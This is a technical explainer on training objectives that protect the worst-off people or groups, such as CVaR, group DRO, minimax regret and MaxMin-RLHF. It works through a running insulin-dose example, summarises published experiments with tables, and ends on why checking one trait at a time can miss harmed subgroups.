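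Unlucky results for typical people make up 9.5% of all outcomes, and each is a loss of 20. The worst 5% of outcomes therefore consists entirely of these, so CVaR at 5% is 20 and the atypical people don't affect it. If the developer instead ranks people by their expected loss, the worst 5% are exactly the atypical people, and CVaR is 10.

Whether CVaR is taken over outcomes or over people affects which policy changes training favors. Suppose a change would cut the loss typical people suffer when unlucky from 20 to 19, but raise the loss atypical people always suffer from 10 to 18. This would lower CVaR over outcomes from 20 to 19 but raise CVaR over people from 10 to 18, so training would favor the change only under the first objective.

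Duchi and colleagues show that the outcome version is never lower than the person version, and that the two agree when a person's traits fully determine the outcome. They favor the person version, but it requires an estimate of each person's expected loss, which one observation per person cannot provide. Running each virtual patient several times provides that estimate. In the example above, only about 1 in 600 typical people would have an average loss as high as 10 after ten runs each.

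We can't rerun a person's outcome to measure their expected loss, so Duchi and colleagues assume that people with similar traits have similar expected losses. Their guarantee weakens quickly as the number of traits grows. With nine traits and one natural setting of the method, halving the guaranteed limit on error takes about 1,000 times as much data, although in their experiments the method did better than one would expect from the guarantee.

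Ranking people instead of outcomes also avoids a bias in policy gradients. When a method ranks outcomes, changing the policy changes how often each outcome occurs, so the usual techniques for reducing noise in the gradient can push the policy in the wrong direction. Greenberg and colleagues prove that this bias disappears when the method ranks tasks or people, because a policy cannot change how common each type of person is. In their experiments, however, the version that discards easy tasks ran each task only once per update, so its ranking still mixed hard tasks with tasks that went badly by chance.

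An insulin experiment shows how easily one tail can be mistaken for the other. In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) used distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the probability of each total return instead of only the mean, so a controller can choose the action with the best CVaR. They trained the controller at α = 0.25 on an open-source version of the UVA/Padova simulator, with random errors in the size and timing of each dose. The share of episodes with dangerously high or low glucose during learning fell from 11.2% to 4.2% for one virtual adult, from 2.3% to 1.4% for another, and from 3.3% to 1.7% for a third.

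But each controller was trained on a single patient, so its tail consisted of that patient's bad days. The 11.2% figure was for one of three patients, and nothing in the objective gave that patient priority over the other two. The baseline controller also optimized CVaR, but with a weaker exploration method. The experiment therefore supports the new exploration method but does not show whether optimizing CVaR is safer than optimizing the mean.

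### Training on the worst simulated bodies

In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained a policy to make a simulated one-legged robot hop without being given the robot's mass, joint damping, inertia or the friction of the ground. In each round they drew 240 sets of these parameters and ran the policy once on each. Updating the policy on only the worst runs from the start made learning unstable, so they used every run for the first 100 rounds and only the worst for the next 100.

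The table shows returns on a grid of test bodies. The first row is for a policy trained on one body with average parameters.

| Runs used for training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, on one average body | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| All, on varied bodies | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Worst 50% | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
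| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Most of the improvement came from training on varied bodies, which more than tripled the 5th percentile without any emphasis on the worst cases. Training on the worst 10% then doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the mean by only 5%. Training on the worst 5% instead barely improved results at the very bottom and reduced everyone else's more. Training on the worst half, a milder emphasis, did slightly worse than no emphasis at both the 5th and 10th percentiles, though this could be chance.

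Rajeswaran and colleagues define their objective over each body's expected return, but their algorithm ranks single runs. This probably mattered little for the hopper, because the trained policy's 10th-percentile return on a given body was close to its mean return on that body. But a person with diabetes eats, exercises and sleeps differently every day, so ranking single runs could fill the worst tenth with ordinary patients having bad weeks.

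They also trained a policy without varying the robot's mass, then tested it on lighter and heavier robots. It worked across a broad range of masses, but not as broad as when mass had varied in training. Emphasizing the worst simulated patients may therefore give some protection to patients the simulator leaves out, but less than including them would.

### Risk over a whole course of treatment

A controller makes many decisions for the same person, and developers can apply CVaR to these in two ways. Static CVaR looks at the total return at the end, and averages over the worst fraction of totals. Iterated CVaR looks at every step and assumes that what happens next will come from the worst fraction of possibilities:

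$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \text{CVaR}_\alpha\left[V(s')\right]$$

*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2022) recommends the static form of a risk-sensitive objective where bad outcomes are bearable, as in finance. It recommends the iterated form where some states are unacceptable, as in clinical treatment.

Under static CVaR, the best policy must keep track of the rewards earned so far in a run. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) describes this as a budget that starts at the threshold and shrinks with each reward. The objective penalizes any budget left at the end. Suppose a controller can earn up to 1 point a day for good glucose control and the threshold for the week is 5. If it has earned 5 points for a patient by Friday, the budget is used up, and how it treats that patient over the weekend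 no longer affects the objective.

Iterated CVaR avoids this but can become extremely cautious, because it gives bad outcomes extra weight at each step and the effect compounds. Over *H* steps, it can treat a sequence of events as up to 1/α^(*H*−1) times as likely as it really is. An insulin controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so even at α = 0.9 the upper limit on this multiplier is more than 10 trillion after one day.

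When people differ in a fixed but hidden way, static CVaR has an advantage that neither paper discusses. Luck averages out over a long run, so the largest total losses fall mostly on people with a poor fit. If the typical people in the earlier example faced a new 10% chance of losing 20 each day, their average daily loss over 30 days would be 2, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The atypical people would still lose 10 a day, so the worst 5% of monthly totals would belong almost entirely to them. Static CVaR over long enough periods therefore comes close to ranking people by expected loss. Iterated CVaR does not, because it responds to bad luck at every step.

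Both forms are slower to learn than the mean. Theorists measure this with regret, the total amount by which a learner falls short of the best policy over *K* episodes. For static CVaR with *S* states and *A* actions, Wang and colleagues prove that in the worst case no algorithm can have regret that grows more slowly than

$$\sqrt{\frac{SAK}{\alpha}}$$

Reaching a given accuracy at α = 0.05 can therefore take about 20 times as many episodes as it does for the mean. Their algorithm achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, if returns are spread smoothly enough. Without that assumption, the guaranteed upper bound is 400 times as many. Du and colleagues' bound for iterated CVaR has an extra factor that can grow exponentially with the number of steps unless every reachable state is reasonably common, because a rare state can dominate the objective and a learner must visit it often enough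 to estimate how bad it is. These results concern small problems with finitely many states, and typical cases may be easier, but they agree with the practical experience that a small α needs a lot of data.

### Choosing a policy by the welfare of the worst-off

Economists have arrived at the same objective from a different direction. Fan, Qi and Xu (2025), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, study rules that decide who gets a treatment on the basis of observed traits. They choose the rule that maximizes the average outcome of the worst-off fraction α after treatment:

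$$W_\alpha(\pi) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} F_\pi^{-1}(u)\,du$$

*F*⁻¹(*u*) is the outcome below which a fraction *u* of people fall under policy *π*. At α = 1, the objective is average welfare. As α approaches zero, it approaches the philosopher John Rawls's principle of doing the best for the least advantaged. The dual form applies here too, so the chosen policy also guards against differences between the people it will serve and those in the study.

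Fan and colleagues motivate their method with a new diabetes drug that helps the low-risk majority and harms some high-risk patients. If the treatment rule has to be simple, maximizing average blood sugar control may mean giving the drug to nearly everyone. They applied the method to data from a large experiment with a US job-training program. Rules aimed at the bottom 25% or 30% of outcomes performed fairly well on a range of other welfare measures. Rules aimed at the bottom 80% could cause substantial losses for the bottom 25%, so a broad definition of "worst-off" can fail to protect the people with the worst outcomes.

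The objective ranks outcomes regardless of their cause, so it does not distinguish bad luck from lasting disadvantage. In one of Fan and colleagues' simulated examples, treatment raises the average outcome of people with a certain trait value from 20.4 to 21.4, but also increases the standard deviation from 1 to 2.8. A rule that maximizes the average treats these people, while a rule that prioritizes the worst-off tenth does not. If the wider spread is due to chance, the second rule denies them a treatment that many would accept despite the risk. If it is due to fixed differences that nobody measured, the same rule protects a group that the treatment harms. Both cases produce the same data when only one outcome is observed per person.

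Kallus applies CVaR to each person's treatment effect rather than their outcome, to focus on the people a treatment affects worst, who may not be the worst-off. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) instead uses the average effect among people with the same measured traits, which can be estimated. In one of its examples, where a negative effect is good, the average effect is −0.1 overall but +0.184 among the worst-affected 90%. The remaining 10% must benefit by about 2.7 on average, which makes the treatment look beneficial overall even though it harms the other 90% on average.

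### A distributional method for hypertension

Chen and Marrero (2026), in *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, address differences between patients. They simulated yearly treatment decisions for US adults aged 50 to 54 with no history of heart attack or stroke, using survey data that represent about 16.7 million people. Each simulated patient had their own risks, and the policy could choose among 21 intensities of treatment, from no drugs to five at full dose. They measured outcomes in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which weight each year of life by health, and discounted future years.

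The method sorts patients into three risk groups and learns a distribution of outcomes for each patient. In each group, the patient with the highest expected outcome becomes the reference. Training penalizes the distance between the two most dissimilar patients in the group, and a further step pulls each patient's predicted distribution toward the reference if the two are too far apart. The method does not optimize CVaR, because the final policy still chooses the action with the best expected outcome.

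| Risk group | Best-off patient, either method | Median patient, standard method | Median patient, boosted | Worst-off patient, standard method | Worst-off patient, boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32.35 | 31.62 | 32.19 | 29.75 | 31.82 |
| Intermediate | 26.63 | 26.08 | 26.35 | 24.46 | 26.26 |
| High | 19.78 | 18.64 | 19.63 | 17.06 | 19.37 |

The worst-off patients gain about two QALYs each and the best-off lose nothing. This gain needs explaining. Each patient could have a separate treatment plan, so helping one did not require harming another, and a standard method that learned perfectly would already have found the best plan for each. The standard method may not have learned perfectly from 42 simulated histories per patient, in which case using information from similar patients could help.

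The other possibility is that the boosted figures are too optimistic. The method moves a patient's predicted outcomes toward those of someone healthier, and Chen and Marrero acknowledge that approximation errors could make predictions differ from true outcomes. In the dose example, suppose an atypical patient were in a group whose reference patient needs 10 units. Moving the atypical patient's predictions toward the reference patient's would make 10 units look ideal, with a predicted loss near zero but a true loss of 36. Calculating the best possible plan for each simulated patient would show how much of the gain is real. This should be feasible because the model has only ten health conditions.

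The finding that no one is worse off also depends on the method's settings. When Chen and Marrero varied its tolerance and mixing weights, the best-off patients had 0.16 to 0.94 fewer QALYs than in the main result.

### Protecting criteria instead of people

Developers of language models have begun to use risk-sensitive objectives too, but some of these protect something else. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, start from the fact that a reply often receives several scores, for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and tone. If training averages them, a reply can make up for a serious failure on one by doing well on another. They replace the average with a soft minimum:

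$$A = -\frac{\ln\,\text{mean}\left(e^{-kZ}\right)}{k} \;\approx\; \text{mean}(Z) - \frac{k}{2}\,\text{variance}(Z)$$

*Z* is the reply's standardized scores, the mean and variance are taken over the criteria, and *k* sets how much the weakest scores matter. The approximation holds when *k* is small or the scores are close together, and a very large *k* gives the minimum score.

Montero and colleagues trained models on medical questions with 5 to 17 criteria each, then tested them on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring rules that researchers checked against physicians' preferences. Their largest model scored 0.254 at its best, compared with 0.207 for a method that averages the standardized scores. By the end of training, the scores were 0.217 and 0.042, a wider gap because the averaging method deteriorated.

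The formula measures variance across criteria for a single reply, not across users. A workout plan could score well on every criterion and still injure a reader recovering from surgery, if no criterion mentions surgery. Montero and colleagues warn that the method may amplify noise from an unreliable score, which is also a weakness of CVaR over outcomes. If the scores came from different types of user instead of different criteria, the same formula would favor replies that serve the worst-served type, but someone would first have to define the types.

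## Can training for the worst-off group protect them?

A developer who can list the groups that matter can train directly for the worst-off group, however small it is. In the dose example, the clinic might have records showing which past patients were atypical but still be unable to tell which type a new patient is. It would then have to give everyone the same dose, but it could use the records to find the dose at which the worse-off type loses least.

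### From a worst group to a set of weights

Worst-group optimization looks for model parameters *θ* that minimize the highest average loss among the listed groups:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

On the right, *q* is a set of weights that add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the weighted loss is highest when all the weight is on the worst group. The weighted form also shows that the objective guards against changes in the population. If no group has a loss above 9, the average loss can't exceed 9 in any mixture of those groups.

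Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced what is now the standard algorithm, group DRO. It alternates between two updates, one to the weights and one to the model:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q L_g(\theta)}}{\sum_{k} q_{k}\,e^{\eta_q L_{k}(\theta)}} \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$$

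The first update multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The second is an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss. The two step sizes *η* control how fast the weights and the model's parameters change. An earlier algorithm picked the worst group at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. Changing the weights gradually also let them prove that the algorithm converges when the loss is convex, and it slowed training by less than 5%.

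In the dose example, the weights start at the population shares and the dose starts at 9.4 units. The step size *η* is 0.02 for the weights and 0.5 for the dose. With squared error, a step size of 0.5 moves the dose straight to the weighted average of what the patients need. In the first round, the atypical patients' weight grows by a factor of e^(0.02 × 29.16), or 1.79, while the typical patients' weight grows by a factor of only 1.01. After rescaling, the atypical patients have a weight of 16.5%, so the dose falls to 9.01 units.

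| Round | Weight on atypical patients | Dose | Loss per typical patient | Loss per atypical patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0% | 9.40 | 0.36 | 29.16 |
| 1 | 16.5% | 9.01 | 0.98 | 25.10 |
| 2 | 24.3% | 8.54 | 2.12 | 20.66 |
| 3 | 31.7% | 8.10 | 3.62 | 16.80 |
| 5 | 41.9% | 7.49 | 6.32 | 12.15 |
| 10 | 49.1% | 7.05 | 8.68 | 9.32 |
| Limit | 50.0% | 7.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |

The weights stop changing when both types of patient have the same loss, which happens at a dose of 7 units. CVaR reaches the same dose only if α is small enough relative to the share of atypical patients. Group DRO would settle at 7 units even if atypical patients made up 1% of the population, because the starting weights affect only how long it takes to get there.

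Fixed equal weights also produce a dose of 7 when there are only two types of patient, but not when a third type needs 9 units. Equal weights then give a dose of 7.67 and leave each atypical patient with a loss of 13.4. Group DRO still settles at 7, because the third type loses only 4 there and its weight shrinks to zero. Sagawa and colleagues show that when the loss is convex, some fixed set of weights gives the worst-group solution, but finding it is as hard as solving the original problem. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, there may be no such weights.

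### Why it failed on large networks

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets where a shortcut gives the right answer for most examples and the wrong one for a few. In Waterbirds, the network classifies birds in photos as waterbirds or landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, the network classifies celebrities' hair as blond or dark, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, it determines whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", so a network can learn to rely on those words. The researchers made each combination of answer and misleading feature a group. The network had no group labels during testing.

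With ordinary training, the network classified 97.3% of the Waterbirds test images correctly, but only 60.0% of those in the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Group DRO with the usual training settings raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% on Waterbirds, but left it at 41.1% on CelebA and raised it only from 65.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI.

The method had little effect because these networks are large enough to fit nearly every training example, including the rare ones. Once every group's training loss is close to zero, no group is clearly the worst, so reweighting the groups has little effect. The errors appear only on new examples. A network can memorize 56 images of waterbirds on land and still classify a new image by its background.

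The researchers solved this by preventing the network from fitting every training example. They either ended training early or penalized large parameters 1,000 to 10,000 times more heavily than usual. The network then had to get some training examples wrong, and the group weights affected which ones. With ordinary training, the heavy penalty made matters worse. The network classified only 21.3% of the worst Waterbirds group correctly, because most of the errors fell on the rare images. With group DRO and the same penalty, it classified 84.6% correctly.

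The table shows test accuracy after Sagawa and colleagues had tuned each method. Equal sampling means drawing every group equally often during training.

| Dataset | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, equal sampling | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
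| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling accounts for most of the gain on the two image datasets, and *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) still describes simple balancing as a strong baseline. But equal sampling failed on MultiNLI, apparently because the network fit the rarest group at the expense of the others.

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, whereas in the dose example it nearly triples the average loss. This is probably because the groups in these datasets don't really conflict. A network that relies on the bird instead of the background can be right about every group, but no single dose is right for both types of patient. The experiment is therefore good evidence that worst-group training can remove a misleading shortcut, but much weaker evidence about how it affects people who need different things from the same policy.

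### A noisy group can take all the weight

Group DRO compares groups by their raw loss, which includes loss that no model could avoid. In the earlier case where patients' needs vary from day to day, this variation adds an unavoidable 49 to each typical patient's expected loss and 9 to each atypical patient's. At a dose of 10 units, the expected loss is 49 for typical patients and 36 + 9 = 45 for atypical patients. Typical patients are worse off, and no other dose would lower their loss, so group DRO puts all the weight on them and gives everyone 10 units. Each atypical patient then has a higher expected loss than under the ordinary average, which gave everyone 9.4 units.

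Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose comparing groups by regret instead, which is another name for the excess loss described earlier:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left[L_g(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L_g(\theta')\right]$$

Subtracting 49 and 9 from the two groups' losses removes the effect of the swings, and the dose returns to 7.

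In an example from Agarwal and Zhang, one group's value is always 0.1 and another's is 0 or 1 with equal chance. A developer must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as the estimate for both groups. The estimate 0.3 is 0.2 away from each group's mean, while 0.6 is 0.1 away from the noisy group's mean and 0.5 away from the other's. Worst-group training chooses 0.6 because its highest expected squared error for either group is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. However, the highest regret is 0.21 for 0.6 and only 0.03 for 0.3, where regret is how much a group's expected error exceeds its error under the better of the two estimates for that group.

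Regret can also choose badly, as Agarwal and Zhang show with another example. Suppose there are three possible models with these losses:

| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimizing regret selects model B, which lowers group 1's loss by 0.01 compared with model C but more than doubles group 2's. This happens because regret compares group 1's loss with its loss under model A, which is perfect for group 1 and far better for it than B or C. No one would use model A, though, because of what it does to group 2. Minimizing raw loss selects model C, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice.

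In their work on patients with different medical tests, Konti and colleagues estimate the lowest loss achievable for each group by training separate models on each group and measuring their loss on held-out patients. They then subtract a margin for uncertainty, because if the estimate were too high, some loss that training could still remove would look unavoidable.

The margin is largest for small groups, where it can do harm. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, it cut the estimated best loss from 0.237 to 0.027, so training treated nearly all of that hospital's loss as avoidable. When the researchers gave four hospitals entirely different measurements, their method did worse than the alternatives, with a worst-group excess loss of 0.219 compared with 0.178 to 0.201. On a much larger US health survey, divided so that the groups' best losses differed, it did better, at 0.278 compared with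 0.299 to 0.373. Their method also changes how groups share a model, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of using excess loss.

### Small groups and uncertain data

Giving a small group more weight also gives more weight to errors in its data. In the dose example, group DRO counts both types of patients equally, so if the clinic overestimates the atypical patients' need by 1 unit, everyone's dose rises by half a unit, compared with a tenth of a unit under the ordinary average.

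In Waterbirds, the smallest group's accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, while the largest group's was only 1.0 point lower. Sagawa and colleagues responded by adding a penalty to each group's training loss before comparing the groups:

$$L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

*n* is the number of training examples in the group and *C* is a constant tuned by the developer. The penalty is larger for small groups, so training gives them more weight than their training loss alone would. Adding the penalty raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Setting *C* too high improved performance on the small groups but reduced it on the large ones.

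A group's data can also mislead when the people the system will serve differ from those in the records. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, prepare for this during training. Before each update, their algorithm alters every record to raise the model's loss on it, with a penalty for large changes. It then applies the group weights to the altered records. They tested it by predicting whether Americans earn more than $50,000, using six groups defined by race and income. They trained it on data in which every level of education was equally common and tested it on data with the natural proportions.

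Worst-group accuracy was 8% with ordinary training, 56% with group DRO and 61% with the new method. The last two figures varied by 4 and 6 points between runs. With ten runs, the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. When the researchers varied the share of highly educated people from 10% to 90% in further tests, their method kept worst-group accuracy at 60% to 63%, compared with 40% to 45% for group DRO. However, they report their method at its best-performing setting, and group DRO has no equivalent setting to tune.

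Privacy protection creates a different problem for small groups. Differential privacy guarantees that changing any one person's record would barely alter the trained model. Training usually achieves this by capping each record's influence on every update and then adding random noise. If worst-group training gives an atypical patient's record five times the normal influence, a cap at the normal level removes the extra influence.

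Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, avoid this by drawing more records from the high-loss group instead of multiplying each record's influence. Drawing a record more often reveals more about it, so they lower the cap for that group to keep the privacy guarantee the same. On handwritten digits in which 8s were rare, worst-group accuracy was 20.4% with standard private training, 62.8% when they multiplied the losses, and 75.2% with their method. For telling men from women in CelebA, the figures were 16.7%, 28.3% and 64.4%.

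Their results for bank fraud were weaker. Worst-group accuracy rose from 0.9% to 46.3%, but guessing at random between fraud and no fraud would get 50% right. They also say their method doesn't sacrifice average accuracy, but their average counts every group equally, so it could hide lower accuracy for the largest group. The privacy rules limit a group's total influence roughly in proportion to its size, so a very small group can still have almost no effect on the model.

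### Missing labels and unlisted groups

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. *ProME* (2026) notes that such labels are costly or impossible to collect for large datasets. Several methods need fewer of them. JTT trains an ordinary model, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. DFR takes a finished network and retrains only its last layer on data with equal numbers from each group. According to *Peel, Don't Whack*, both still need some group-labeled examples for validation. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports results competitive with DFR, and better on MultiNLI, without using any group labels.

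Developers can also try to infer the labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy, a tool that clusters examples by what the model relied on. In the worst case, its labels for a minority group were only 20% accurate. Training with its labels usually helped less than training with the true ones.

Worst-group training can tolerate many labeling errors, provided the labeled group still contains a high concentration of the people who need help. In the dose example, if the clinic labeled its old records with the 90% accurate test described earlier, only half of the patients labeled atypical would really be atypical. Group DRO would still settle at 7 units, as it does with perfect labels. If only a fifth of them were really atypical, it would settle at 8.8 units, and each atypical patient's loss would be 23.04. Sagawa and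 colleagues similarly found in additional experiments that group DRO could maintain high worst-group accuracy with imperfectly specified groups.

Group DRO may not help a group that is missing from its list. If the clinic lists only men and women, and a tenth of each are atypical, group DRO gives the same 9.4 units as the ordinary average, because the two groups' losses are always equal. If 12% of men and 8% of women were atypical, it would give 9.28 units, the best single dose for men, and each atypical patient's loss would fall only from 29.16 to 27.9. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that methods using group labels assume the relevant groups are already known.

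### Training a chatbot for its least satisfied raters

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied worst-group training to chatbots. They prove that a chatbot trained on one pooled reward must fall short of what it could do for a group, by an amount that grows as the group becomes smaller and its preferences more distinctive. Their alternative is to learn a separate reward *r* for each group *u* and maximize the lowest one:

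$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\left[r_u(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D(\pi, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the chatbot's reply, and the last term penalizes moving too far from the starting model.

The groups don't have to be labeled in advance, but the developer must choose how many there are. The algorithm starts with that many reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices. It then refits each reward model to its own raters and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. In the final stage, it finds the group with the lowest average reward at each step and updates the chatbot to raise that group's reward. *MPO* (2025) observes that maximizing the lowest group's reward amounts to maximizing a weighted sum of the rewards under the least favorable weights, which makes this method the chatbot counterpart of group DRO.

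In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive movie reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on one pooled reward produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. Training with MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short. These preferences are compatible, so one model could satisfy both groups.

Chakraborty and colleagues then used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing raters from pairs of groups with different preferences. The algorithm sorted all raters into the correct groups within four rounds. A pooled reward model predicted the second group's choices 70.4% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42.0% of the time when the second group was outnumbered ten to one. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred the trained chatbot to the original model.

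| Pair of groups | MaxMin, first / second group | Pooled reward, equal sizes | Pooled reward, second group outnumbered 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

A figure below 50% means the group would have been better off with the original model. Training on a pooled reward put the second group below 50% in all three pairs when that group was heavily outnumbered.

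This comparison overstates MaxMin's advantage. Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained it on groups of equal size, so the fair comparison is with the middle column, where its advantage for the second group is 2 to 8 points. They used only 50 test prompts, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't show how MaxMin performs when one group is small.

Rewards are also hard to compare between groups. A reward model predicts which of two replies people will choose using only the difference between the replies' scores, so adding 5 points to every score in one group's model would not change its predictions. But that group might then no longer have the lowest reward, in which case MaxMin would stop training for it. A developer therefore has to fix each group's zero point. Using regret would do this, because regret compares a group's reward with the best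 reward it could get, and a constant added to both cancels.

### When the worst-off group is also small

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested MaxMin on small minorities by repeating the movie review experiment with minority shares from 1% to 20%. The minority's scores fell as its share shrank, and they approached parity with the majority's only at a share of about 20%. The objective gives a small group full priority, but the algorithm has to learn what the group wants from that group's comparisons alone. The error in a group's reward model shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. If a 5% minority supplies 50 of 1,000 comparisons and the majority supplies the other 950, the error in the minority's reward model is about 4.4 times as large.

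Their remedy assumes that groups care about many of the same features of a reply but weigh them differently. Each group's reward parameters are

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u$$

where *B* describes the shared features and *w* contains the group's own weights. The algorithm learns *B* from everyone's comparisons, so a small group has to supply only enough data to estimate a few weights. Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound for this method that depends on the total number of comparisons instead of the group's own. It can't hold for arbitrarily small groups without further assumptions, because only a group's own choices can show how it weighs the features.

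Identifying the worst-off group may also require more data. In the researchers' analysis, the number of comparisons needed can grow with the inverse fourth power of the gap between the groups, so halving the gap could require 16 times as many. The same analysis implies that the group with the lowest reward is the one whose preferences are spread most evenly over possible replies. If so, MaxMin may sometimes concentrate on the people who care least about which reply they get.

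In the later conference version, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on movie reviews and grade-school math. In the math task, the majority mostly wanted short answers, while the minority mostly wanted the chatbot to teach by asking guiding questions. The table compares each method with a chatbot trained with MaxMin on the groups' true rewards. It shows how often the method's replies scored higher for the minority than that chatbot's replies, which would be about half the time if the two were equally good.

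| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared features | Math, MaxMin | Math, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The paper's reported gain of up to 20% in win rate comes from the math task with a 5% minority, where the win rate rose from 4.9% to 25.3%. MaxMin also did worst there, despite having more minority data than at 1%, so some of the gain may reflect an unlucky MaxMin training run. On reviews, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 7.5 points. On math, sharing features helped at minority shares of 10% or less but did worse than MaxMin at 15% and 20%, where the minority supplied enough data for a separate reward model to work better.

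Neither method won more than 32% of the time in any setting. Sharing features therefore reduces the disadvantage of being a small group, but most of the shortfall remains, even in experiments where the researchers knew each rater's group.

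## Can an audit find the groups a system harms?

Worst-group training needs a list of groups, while a subgroup audit looks for groups that a finished system serves badly. The simplest audits compare results by sex, then by age, then by race. Checking one trait at a time can miss serious harm even when the records contain every trait needed to find it.

### Fair on each trait, unfair on the combination

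Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, construct a simple case. Half of a population is black and half is white, and half of each race is male. A classifier accepts every black man and every white woman, and rejects every black woman and every white man. It accepts 50% of men, women, black people and white people, so comparing acceptance rates by race alone or by sex alone does not reveal that the classifier rejects two subgroups entirely. The researchers call this fairness gerrymandering, and note that it can happen unintentionally.

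The dose example can produce the same pattern. Suppose sex and age each divide the clinic's patients in half, independently of each other. Atypical patients make up 20% of younger women and 20% of older men, and there are none among the other patients. At the usual dose of 9.4 units, the average losses are:

| | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 6.12 | 0.36 | 3.24 |
| Men | 0.36 | 6.12 | 3.24 |
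| Both sexes | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.24 |

Younger women and older men lose 17 times as much on average as the other patients, but the average loss for each sex and each age band equals the overall average, so an audit by sex or age alone would miss the difference. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common fairness algorithms also often satisfy their constraints on single traits while substantially violating them on combinations.

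Checking every combination of traits quickly becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no traits give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, complete profiles. But a group can also be defined by only some of the traits, as "older men" is by age and sex. Each trait can then be present, absent or unspecified, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, groups. With 20 traits there are about 3.5 billion. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) notes that practical tools seldom consider more than two or three protected traits.

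Finer groups also contain fewer people. O'Neill and Costello sorted the people in Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, into sets that shared all the same recorded traits. Of the non-white people, 37% were in sets of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. Audits therefore tend to have the least evidence about the people they are often meant to protect.

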